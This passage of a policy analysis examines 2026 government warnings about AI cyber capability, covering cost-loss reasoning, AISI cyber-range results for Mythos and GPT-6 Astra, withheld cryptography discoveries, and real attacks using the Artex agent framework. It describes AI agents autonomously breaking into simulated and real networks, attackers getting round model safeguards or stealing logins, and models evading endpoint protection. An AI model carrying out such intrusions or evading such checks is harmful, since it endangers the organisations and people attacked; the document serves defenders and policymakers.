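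The threshold also varies widely between recipients. A small accountancy practice might face £20,000 of work to avoid a £100,000 loss, which gives a threshold of 20%. A water company might face £2 million of work to avoid a £200 million loss, which gives 1%. A 10% chance of attack would therefore justify the work for the water company but not for the accountancy practice. Forecasters can allow for this difference by publishing the probability, so that each user can compare it with their own threshold. The 2026 advisories mostly gave no probability. The next best option is to address costly advice only to those with a low threshold, as the Canadian agency did when it told operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to work disconnected.

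Even a published probability may be the wrong one for a firm to use. In the model, p is the chance that the firm will suffer the loss during the period the work covers. Agencies tend to forecast something broader, such as whether attackers will have a certain capability by a certain year. If there is a 50% chance that they will, and a 5% chance that they would then use it successfully against the firm, the firm's p is 2.5%. That is too low to justify £200,000 of emergency work but high enough to justify the version with a net cost of £50,000, so the decision can depend on how much of the work was overdue.

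### Why waiting for the first attack can be too late

The main argument for warning before anyone has seen an attack is that much security work is slow, so defenders who wait for an attack may not finish it in time.

Suppose that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and that a hospital needs a year to replace an old system that no longer gets patches. If a company announces a powerful new model in January, attackers will first be able to download a comparable one sometime between May and July. A hospital that starts replacing its system in January will finish the following January, after six to eight months of exposure. If it waits for the first attack, it will be exposed for at least a year, and longer if nobody recognises that attack. The early warning shortens the exposure by four to six months, though it doesn't eliminate it.

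Waiting also has advantages, because evidence keeps arriving. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, ASD knew far more about what the model could and could not do. A firm loses little by waiting for such evidence if it can take a precaution in a day, but it may lose a lot if it needs a year. The need for lead time therefore supports early warnings about replacing old systems, dividing up networks and hiring staff, but gives much less support to demanding that everyone install a particular patch tonight. Even routine patching advice may need to come early, though, because a firm that patches four times a year may need months to learn to patch daily.

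Encryption is the extreme case. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agency said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they could. If an adversary copies a message today and breaks its encryption in 2032, the sender can do nothing in 2031 to protect it. Switching is also slow. A presidential order of June 2026 had given US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

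The argument holds only if an open-weight model that matches frontier models on general tests also matches them at breaking into networks. Attackers must also be able to afford the hardware and build the surrounding software, and they must want to use the model. A criminal gang that already gets in with stolen passwords has little reason to run a large model to look for zero-days. Each of these conditions is another factor to multiply p by, which makes p smaller.

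But attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model. They might steal a frontier model, get round its safeguards or use someone else's login, as the people who reached Mythos through a supplier's systems reportedly did. In that case, four to six months is too long an estimate.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise, a decision about whether to warn has four possible outcomes.

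| | Attack comes | No attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Agency warns | Hit | False alarm |
| Agency stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, combines these outcomes with the cost-loss model. If users always act on a warning, hits and false alarms each cost C, misses cost L, and correct silences cost nothing. Suppose the firm from the earlier example faces a 10% chance of attack on each of 100 separate occasions. If the agency warns every time, the firm spends £20 million on precautions, and 90 of the 100 warnings are false alarms. If the agency never warns, the firm suffers ten attacks and loses £40 million, twice what the precautions would have cost.

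Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* uses Aesop's fable to work out when a warning is justified. It puts the cost of the villagers' response at $60, for six people losing an hour's work, and the loss from a wolf attack at $600, for three sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his cries could be false alarms without his being at fault. On this reading, the villagers were irrational to stop responding.

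An agency has to deal with the villagers it has, though. Roulston and Smith's model lets compliance fall as false alarms rise. In the simplest version, the share of people who act on warnings, q, equals the probability w at which the forecaster starts to warn, so that a forecaster who warns at 30% gets 30% compliance. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, and c stands for C/L, the average cost as a fraction of L is

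J = 1/2 + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2

The 1/2 is the cost if nobody ever acts, the middle term is what people spend on precautions, and the last term is the loss they avoid. Setting q equal to w and minimizing J gives a threshold of about 58%, both when precautions are very cheap and for the firm with a cost-loss ratio of 5%. If people always acted on warnings, the firm's threshold would be 5%. Roulston and Smith note that the UK's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, which would look far too high if everyone complied.

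This is a serious objection to warning early, but it has limits even in the same model. When Roulston and Smith made confident forecasts rare, as they are for extreme events, and made users very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut costs by less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever come. A new kind of cyber attack is probably closer to this case than to the simple one. If so, recipients' intolerance of false alarms makes every warning less valuable, but an agency gains little by holding warnings back. Roulston and Smith also admit that the relation between false alarms and compliance is "poorly understood", and they chose its shape largely for convenience.

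Richard Betts, an American political scientist, described the same trade-off in military intelligence in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). A more sensitive warning system lowers the risk of surprise but produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive. In the spring of 1973, Israel went on a costly alert against an Egyptian attack that did not come, and it was slower to react that October, when Egypt did attack. An agency can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms only by getting better evidence.

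Betts also thought that the leaders who received intelligence were more often to blame for disasters than the people who collected it. If he was right, publishing early is only a small part of the job. An agency gets no benefit from a correct warning if the recipients file the advisory and change nothing.

No-regret measures, which are worth taking even if no attack comes, offer some protection against the loss of trust. A firm that improved its patching in response to a false alarm still has better security for its money. Giving a probability also helps, since an agency that gave a 10% chance of an attack isn't obviously wrong if none happens. Neither will help much with a director who remembers only that the government warned of an attack within months and none came.

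### Other costs of warning early

While security staff prepare for a possible attack, they aren't dealing with the attacks already happening. The cost-loss model can account for this if C includes the value of what the staff would otherwise have achieved. If £200,000 of their time would have prevented £300,000 of ordinary fraud, C is £300,000 and the firm's threshold is 7.5%. Most of what the agencies recommended in 2026 avoids this conflict, because the same patches stop both current and future attackers. The conflict remains for board workshops on superhuman hackers and for new detection products whose only selling point is AI, and a frightening advisory makes both easier to sell.

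Agencies can also lend their authority to companies. A company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, and the claim sounds more credible once a government has repeated it. In December 2026, US agencies issued a warning based on what AI companies had told them. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, then declared their strong support for the government's push. A reader could mistake the government's warning and the eight companies' support for nine independent judgements.

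A claim can be true even if the company making it benefits from it, and an agency that repeats the claim can say who made it and whether the agency has checked it. Organisations' need for lead time justifies warning them before the first attack, but not before the first independent test if that test is only a week away. AISI published its test of Mythos six days after Anthropic's announcement, and a six-day delay makes little difference to an organisation that needs a year to replace a system.

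Finally, criminals read advisories, so an agency that announces a new capability tells them that it exists and is worth looking for. This objection was weak in April, because Anthropic had already announced Mythos publicly and the agencies named no flaw that anyone could attack. It is much stronger when the public first learns of a discovery from the agency's warning, as happened with encryption in December.

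### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

Suppose an agency warns of an attack, organisations prepare, and the attackers fail or don't try. An observer who sees no attack will count the warning as a false alarm. Under this "preparedness paradox", the better people respond to a warning, the less evidence there is that they needed it. The Israeli alert of 1973, for example, may not have been a false alarm, because the mobilisation might have deterred Egypt.

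A warning that works can look unnecessary because the attacks it prevented never happen. But an agency can easily use this reasoning to defend a bad warning, claiming that it was right if attacks come and that its advice worked if they don't. For the second claim to be credible, the agency has to say how the warning can be tested before the results are in.

To be checked later, a warning must state an event, a date and a probability. It also helps to choose an event that precautions won't suppress. Good patching reduces successful break-ins but doesn't stop attackers from trying, so attempts are a better measure. An agency might forecast, for example, that within a year attackers will be trying to exploit a quarter of serious flaws within a day of the patch's release. It could check this with unpatched decoy computers. If attempts on the decoys rose sharply while break-ins at real firms stayed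 flat, that would suggest the warning was right and the defences held. If the attempts never came, the agency could not credit its advice for their absence.

Researchers can also compare organisations that followed the advice with similar ones that didn't, though careful organisations tend to differ in other ways too. One outcome can't show whether a 60% forecast was sound. An agency has to make many such forecasts and show that roughly six in ten came true, which means keeping a public list of the ones that failed.

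### Telling only a few people

An agency that has learned of a danger can also warn privately, as is normal with software flaws. The finder tells the supplier, who writes a patch, and the public hears about the flaw when the patch is ready. Project Glasswing was an example. The method works because one supplier can fix the flaw for everyone, usually within weeks.

The discoveries made public in December 2026 did not fit this pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. No single supplier could issue a patch,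 because practically everyone would need to replace their encryption.

The government first tried to keep the matter quiet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking to it privately since the summer. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. Reuters then added Google to the companies named, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), and said the NSA was considering security clearances for such research and a "first look" at important results. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has disputed the reports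 that it asked for a pause.

There is a good case for secrecy, because a published method would help attackers at once but defenders only after years of work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such research and when. But secrecy gives defenders more time only while nobody else makes the same discovery, and two companies had already made discoveries of this kind independently. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that is even roughly right, a pause could use up much of the American lead long before most organisations had replaced their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from finding the same things. Both companies were moving their own systems to the new encryption by the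 first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

As a compromise, the US agencies announced on 2 December that the discoveries existed and told everyone to hurry, but did not say which encryption was affected. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Experts had to urge calm the next day (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*), and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

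*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how people relied on hints when official information was missing. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main types of web encryption were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used standard was "broken", in the cryptographers' sense. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian worries that panic leads to rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down.

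In the cost-loss model, the vagueness raised C. A bank that doesn't know which kind of key is weak can't replace that kind first, so it has to treat everything as urgent or guess. The secrecy was also incomplete. The NSA's guidance listed several encryption methods that operators should remove, without saying that anyone had broken them. Soghoian writes that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this list that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack a common family of keys without a quantum computer. A foreign intelligence service could make the same inference, and has more people to work on it.

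Naming the affected methods while withholding the technique would probably have been better. It would have helped defenders decide what to work on first, though it would also have made attackers a little more certain where to look. The argument is weaker if a capable rival could reconstruct the attack from the names alone, which outsiders can't judge.

They also can't judge whether the NSA is the right body to decide. The agency protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used encryption can threaten the systems it protects and help it break into others. If the NSA sees every such discovery first, it will sometimes have to choose between warning the public and keeping the weakness secret for its own use.

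## The capability tests behind the warnings

When national agencies began warning about Mythos in April 2026, the main evidence of its capabilities was Anthropic's own account and, from 13 April, AISI's independent evaluation. Singapore, the Isle of Man and New Zealand published late enough to use both.

Britain's AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, and in March 2026 it published a joint post with the NCSC on how defenders could use frontier AI and prepare for it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

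### Anthropic's own evidence

In its system card for Mythos, a document describing the model's abilities and safety test results, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in many scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of the tests was CyberGym, a standard set of tasks in which an AI agent tries to exploit vulnerabilities in real software. Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, so Mythos failed about half as often. A model can also score well because it saw the answers during training, and Anthropic described its efforts to limit this.

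Anthropic also had Mythos search real programs for zero-days. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that the company had worried most about Mythos's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks and combine several of them into a complete attack. The paper called this a "step-change" over earlier models and one of the main reasons for restricting the release.

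Searching for zero-days is a realistic test because nobody has planted the flaws. But outsiders could check very few of the results in April, when most details were still confidential. The test also makes models hard to compare, because suppliers fix the flaws the first model finds and the next model then searches different software. An agency that read the announcement had good reason to think Mythos could find serious flaws, but little basis for judging how much better it was than models attackers could already use.

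### How a cyber range works

AISI began with "capture-the-flag" challenges, self-contained puzzles in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, but an intruder in a company network has to use many skills in the right order. A cyber range tests this in a simulated network, where AISI's experts arrange vulnerabilities so that exploiting one makes it possible to reach the next. The range called "The Last Ones" has 32 of these steps, from looking around the network to taking control of all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI records how many steps the model completes, so the result is useful even if the model gets stuck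 halfway.

The model has several advantages over a real attacker. It starts inside the network, because AISI assumes that someone has already gained access. AISI tells it to attack and gives it up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The model still has to work out the route through the network.

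A model that fails a test within the token limit might still succeed if an attacker paid for a longer attempt. Mythos was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

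A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and did not complete the range, so the test gave little information about its ability to attack industrial systems.

AISI concluded that Mythos could autonomously attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

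AISI's test independently confirmed only part of what Anthropic had announced. AISI had built the vulnerabilities into the range, so completing it did not show that Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's zero-day findings, in turn, did not show that the model could move through a company network. By mid-April an agency had reasonable evidence for both abilities, but most of the evidence for each came from one organisation.

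Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 11% to 60%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer checkpoint of Mythos, a version saved later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be luck, though the success on Cooling Tower also suggests improvement. A government that cites a test of "Mythos" therefore needs to say which version it means, because the results can go out of date even if no new product is released.

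OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's conclusion that the recent gains extended beyond one family of models. This was arguably more important for the advisories than the improvement in Mythos, because Anthropic could keep its own model from the public but could not control what its competitors released.

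An attacker can retry, so a model with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.7⁵). In a real network they probably wouldn't be independent, because the same obstacle may stop the model every time, and a failed attempt may alert defenders, which The Last Ones did not include.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December the NCSC warned of a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. The new evidence came from a much harder test, whose results AISI published the same day. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that had stronger security and no planted route.

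The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its network, which has separate parts for corporate systems, management and research. The defences include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for the company's systems. AISI gave it one objective, to gain administrative control of the research part, and no instructions on how to do so.

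GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, a slightly weaker result because it excludes any unfinished runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

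| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
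| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These amounts would deter hardly anyone, but they cover only the use of the model. They exclude the work of preparing the test and whatever a criminal would spend on getting a model without safeguards.

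The models' methods matter as much as their success rate. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. Defenders cannot assume that such a model will fail just because a system has no obvious way in.

According to Constantin, AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability on OpenAI's own danger scale. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is much closer to the second condition than to the first because it is one network rather than many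 real critical systems.

### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. Individual machines had automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert and shut the intruder out. A good security team would have a lot of time to notice something during a 15-hour run.

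Several technical details also helped the models. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. The software was missing patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines in between. This accidental shortcut makes "no planted attack path" a little less impressive than it sounds.

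The router mistake probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range every time, and the newer models still had to defeat well-protected systems once they could reach them. A rerun with the router corrected would show how much the mistake helped.

Other features could make real companies easier to attack than Zero Energy. The range had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that many firms keep running, and no employees for an attacker to deceive. It was also small and ran entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. Success or failure on the range is therefore an imperfect guide to how a model would perform against a real company. AISI also thought that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve the results.

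### Evidence from real software

Tests on real software avoid some of these problems. In the best-known result from the spring, Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws that Mythos had found in Firefox. Mozilla maintains the browser and was in a good position to judge whether the flaws were real, so the figure is stronger evidence of the model's ability to find flaws than Anthropic's announcement alone.

Mozilla's results are weak evidence of an ability to attack networks. Mozilla wanted to find as many flaws as possible and could repair each one whether or not anyone could exploit it, but an attacker needs one that is exploitable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit for it, and points out that an attacker must be able to do both. Even a working browser exploit usually gives an attacker a foothold on one computer,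 and the attacker must still get from there to the data worth stealing. AISI's ranges test that later part of the attack.

A defender also has advantages when looking for flaws. Mozilla can give a model the source code, ask its own engineers about a doubtful result and run the search as often as it likes without hiding. A criminal can do much of this with Firefox too, whose code is public, but not with a bank's private systems.

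By the autumn, the increase in fixes had spread well beyond one browser. Martin reported on 3 November that, according to Richard Horne, large suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received patches for more than a thousand in a month. These totals are a poor measure of what attackers can do, because they include minor flaws and depend on how hard people look for them.

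Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests that are closer to what an attacker would need to do. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gives them concrete objectives on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found and exploited several zero-days that the older model had missed, including some in widely deployed software and mobile systems. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A perfect score on one test, such as GPT-6 Astra's on Zero Energy, is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do against real targets in general.

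AISI has also used frontier models to protect its own systems. In a two-week exercise, several models looked for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and AISI staff found and fixed several real issues. The exercise tested defence, but intruders also look for configuration mistakes.

### A jump or the existing trend

Anthropic described Mythos as a leap and a step-change, while AISI called it "a step up" at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly. The difference affects how agencies should warn. They can forecast when ability will reach a dangerous level and warn well in advance if it grows steadily, but if it grows in jumps, they may learn of each one only when a company announces it.

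AISI measures the trend with "time horizons". It estimates how long each of a set of cyber tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, the answer was 16 minutes. If the time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year. Removing any one model from the data left the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend on a single result. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the February trend.

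It is hard to say how far above the trend Mythos is. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of the limit on the ranges. These tasks therefore can't be used to measure how much harder a task it could do. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

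The evidence for a jump is strongest in exploit development. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos a major advance in that ability. Software engineering, a broader skill, shows less sign of a jump. METR, a research non-profit, measures it in a similar way, and AISI calculated from METR's results that the time horizon for software engineering had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos shortened the doubling time only to 4 months.

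Testing models on complete intrusions can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model must get every one right. If it has the same chance s of succeeding at each step, its chance of finishing is s³². At 90% per step, it finishes about 3% of the time, and at 96.3%, about 30% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help to explain how ASD could report that Mythos was not dramatically better at individual tasks and yet was the first to complete an intrusion.

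Both descriptions of Mythos are therefore partly right. Mythos completed an average of six more steps than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, which is a substantial gain but not a break with earlier models. The number of completed attacks rose from zero to three. An agency that tracked only completed attacks would have been surprised, but it could have seen from the step counts that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway on average.

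The same effect may have contributed to the result on Zero Energy, where OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within a few releases. AISI was watching the trend more closely than almost anyone, yet it expected the range to last longer. Agencies should probably assume that some warnings will come late, even if the underlying progress is fairly smooth.

### From a test result to a threat

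A model's success on a cyber range doesn't by itself put any company in danger. Someone has to get hold of the model, want to use it against the company and know how to run it. The attack then has to go undetected long enough to do harm. If the attacker could have done the same damage with ordinary tools, the model has added little to the threat.

AISI assumed in its range tests that an attacker would have access to the model. A real attacker's access depends on whether a company releases the model, how well the safeguards work and how soon an open-weight model catches up. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5. Safeguards are tested separately from the ranges, and an agency needs both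 kinds of test because a very capable model that refuses to attack is less dangerous than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download and alter.

Tests on a cyber range can't measure intent. AISI told the models to attack, so the results don't show what the models would do unprompted or what criminals and foreign governments plan to do. Agencies have to judge those plans from intelligence and past attacks, and they may well have relevant information that they can't publish.

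The tests gave partial evidence of how much skill an attacker would need. On Zero Energy, AISI supplied an objective and the models did the rest, which suggests that an attacker would need much less expertise than before. But specialists had prepared the network connection and the software around the model, and the model began with access to the network. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Researchers could measure this by giving people of different abilities the same task, some with a model and some without, and comparing their results. A model might help a novice a great deal but mainly save an expert time, and these two findings would call for different warnings.

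Detection was the largest gap in the April evidence, since The Last Ones had no defensive tools. Zero Energy filled part of that gap by adding automated protection, but nobody was there to respond to alarms. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark linked to the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that the models it covered could get past some of the protection on individual machines. They also left warning signals, missed hidden ways in and varied a lot from one run to the next, and it concluded that they were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". That verdict predates the Astra models, which were far more consistent on Zero Energy. Their consistency doesn't show that they were better at avoiding detection, because a model could set off alarms there and still succeed.

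Most of these tests also compare a new model with older models, but defenders need to know how much it adds to what attackers can already do. Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which shows that Mythos is better than Opus 4.6. It doesn't show how much more a ransomware gang could steal with Mythos than with the passwords and hacking tools the gang already has. AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones gives some idea of how much human labour a model could replace, but saving labour is most useful to attackers who are short of it. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but judged that the tools involved gave the typical attacker no new capability.

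## What was seen in real attacks afterwards

Attackers were using AI well before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and AI developers had said so. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last three months of 2025 attackers increasingly used AI to save time on studying targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. Using AI this way speeds up an attack without changing what kind of attack it is.

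Anthropic had reported in November 2025 that it had stopped a more serious attack, an espionage campaign in which the attackers used its model Claude as an agent (a program that chooses and carries out its own next steps). The law firm Paul, Weiss described it to clients as the first documented case of a large-scale attack orchestrated by AI. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used only about as many techniques as those it rated medium-risk. The campaign differed in that an agent linked the techniques.

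ANSSI's denials, published less than three months later, are compatible with this. They concerned French targets, systems that can carry out a whole attack alone, and zero-days found by AI. An agent that links the stages of an attack on a spy's orders is not carrying out the whole attack alone, and Anthropic's analysis emphasizes the orchestration rather than any new vulnerability.

So "no misuse seen" could be true or false in April 2026, depending on what counted as misuse.

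| What counts as misuse | Known by early April 2026 | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI in attacks | Yes, in the NCSC's assessment of January 2024 | Yes |
| An AI agent linking the stages of an attack | Yes, in Anthropic's report of November 2025 | Yes, in several countries |
| Use of Mythos in an attack | No | The FBI names Claude models as an option for attackers, but not Mythos |
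| Exploiting a zero-day that AI found | No confirmed case known to ANSSI | Not among the incidents the NCSC described |

Singapore's "no indications" statement was fair about the narrow capability it referred to, but a manager could have misread it to mean that criminals weren't using AI. Criminals had by then been using it for at least two years. By June the Five Eyes agencies were using the broadest meaning.

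### Artex

In July 2026 a developer calling himself "Autumn-27" put a free program named Artex on the software-sharing site GitHub. Artex is an "agentic offensive framework", which connects a language model, supplied by the user, to ordinary security-testing tools. The user states a goal in plain words, and the model plans the work, runs the tools, reads the results and decides what to try next. Companies use such software to test their own defences. Artex is a harness of the kind ASD described in August.

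Criminals had started using ARTEX by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November. The FBI listed victims in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors around the world. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after first choosing a target. In South Korea, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from financial institutions.

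The attackers' choice of model matters more than the list of victims for judging the April warnings. Artex works with frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined, mainly cheap "Flash" versions of DeepSeek. The FBI said attackers used them because they were capable enough, cost little and had no visible safeguards against this use.

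Both criminals and state-backed groups used Artex. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that Microsoft linked the tool to Chinese state-backed attackers who had compromised ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. Amazon found China-linked groups using Artex to steal logins for AI services. The groups then used the computing available through those logins to search for more logins.

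The developer said that malicious users had abused his tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and withdrew it on 8 October. By then other people had copies, and there was a commercial version. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) counted 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About nine in ten of them (7,596) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers, who presumably took more interest once the tool was in the news, so the figure doesn't measure the number of attackers. It still suggests that withdrawing the original did little to stop the spread.

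### The attack on the European Commission

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It told the public on 19 November, after Politico first reported the attack. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, but would not name the tool or the attackers.

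Politico reported that CERT-EU, the security service for EU institutions, had identified the link to Artex. The Record's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* adds that the attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused part of that disruption.

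Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole". That does not rule out a breach affecting some of them, and the Commission had notified affected individuals. He knew of no ransom demand.

The October attack was the first that the EU reported as using an AI tool, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). It was also the Commission's third disclosed cyber incident of the year, though officials have not linked the three. The disclosures of the earlier two didn't mention AI. The attackers may not have used it, or they may have left no sign of it.

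### Two NCSC statements three weeks apart

On 3 November, when the NCSC's annual review came out, Martin reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in vulnerabilities that suppliers were finding and fixing. On 24 November, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on the agency's blog, that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This doesn't show that the NCSC had changed its mind, because Martin was comparing exploitation with the number of vulnerabilities being found and fixed, while the blog post was about attacks that used AI.

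The early November statement was about the exploitation of software flaws, while the later one was about attacks involving AI, however the attacker got in. Faisal's *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* lists the weaknesses involved, including passwords that staff had accidentally published, unchanged default passwords, and badly configured systems. A supplier's patch doesn't fix a published password, so attacks of this sort could double without adding to a count of exploited software flaws.

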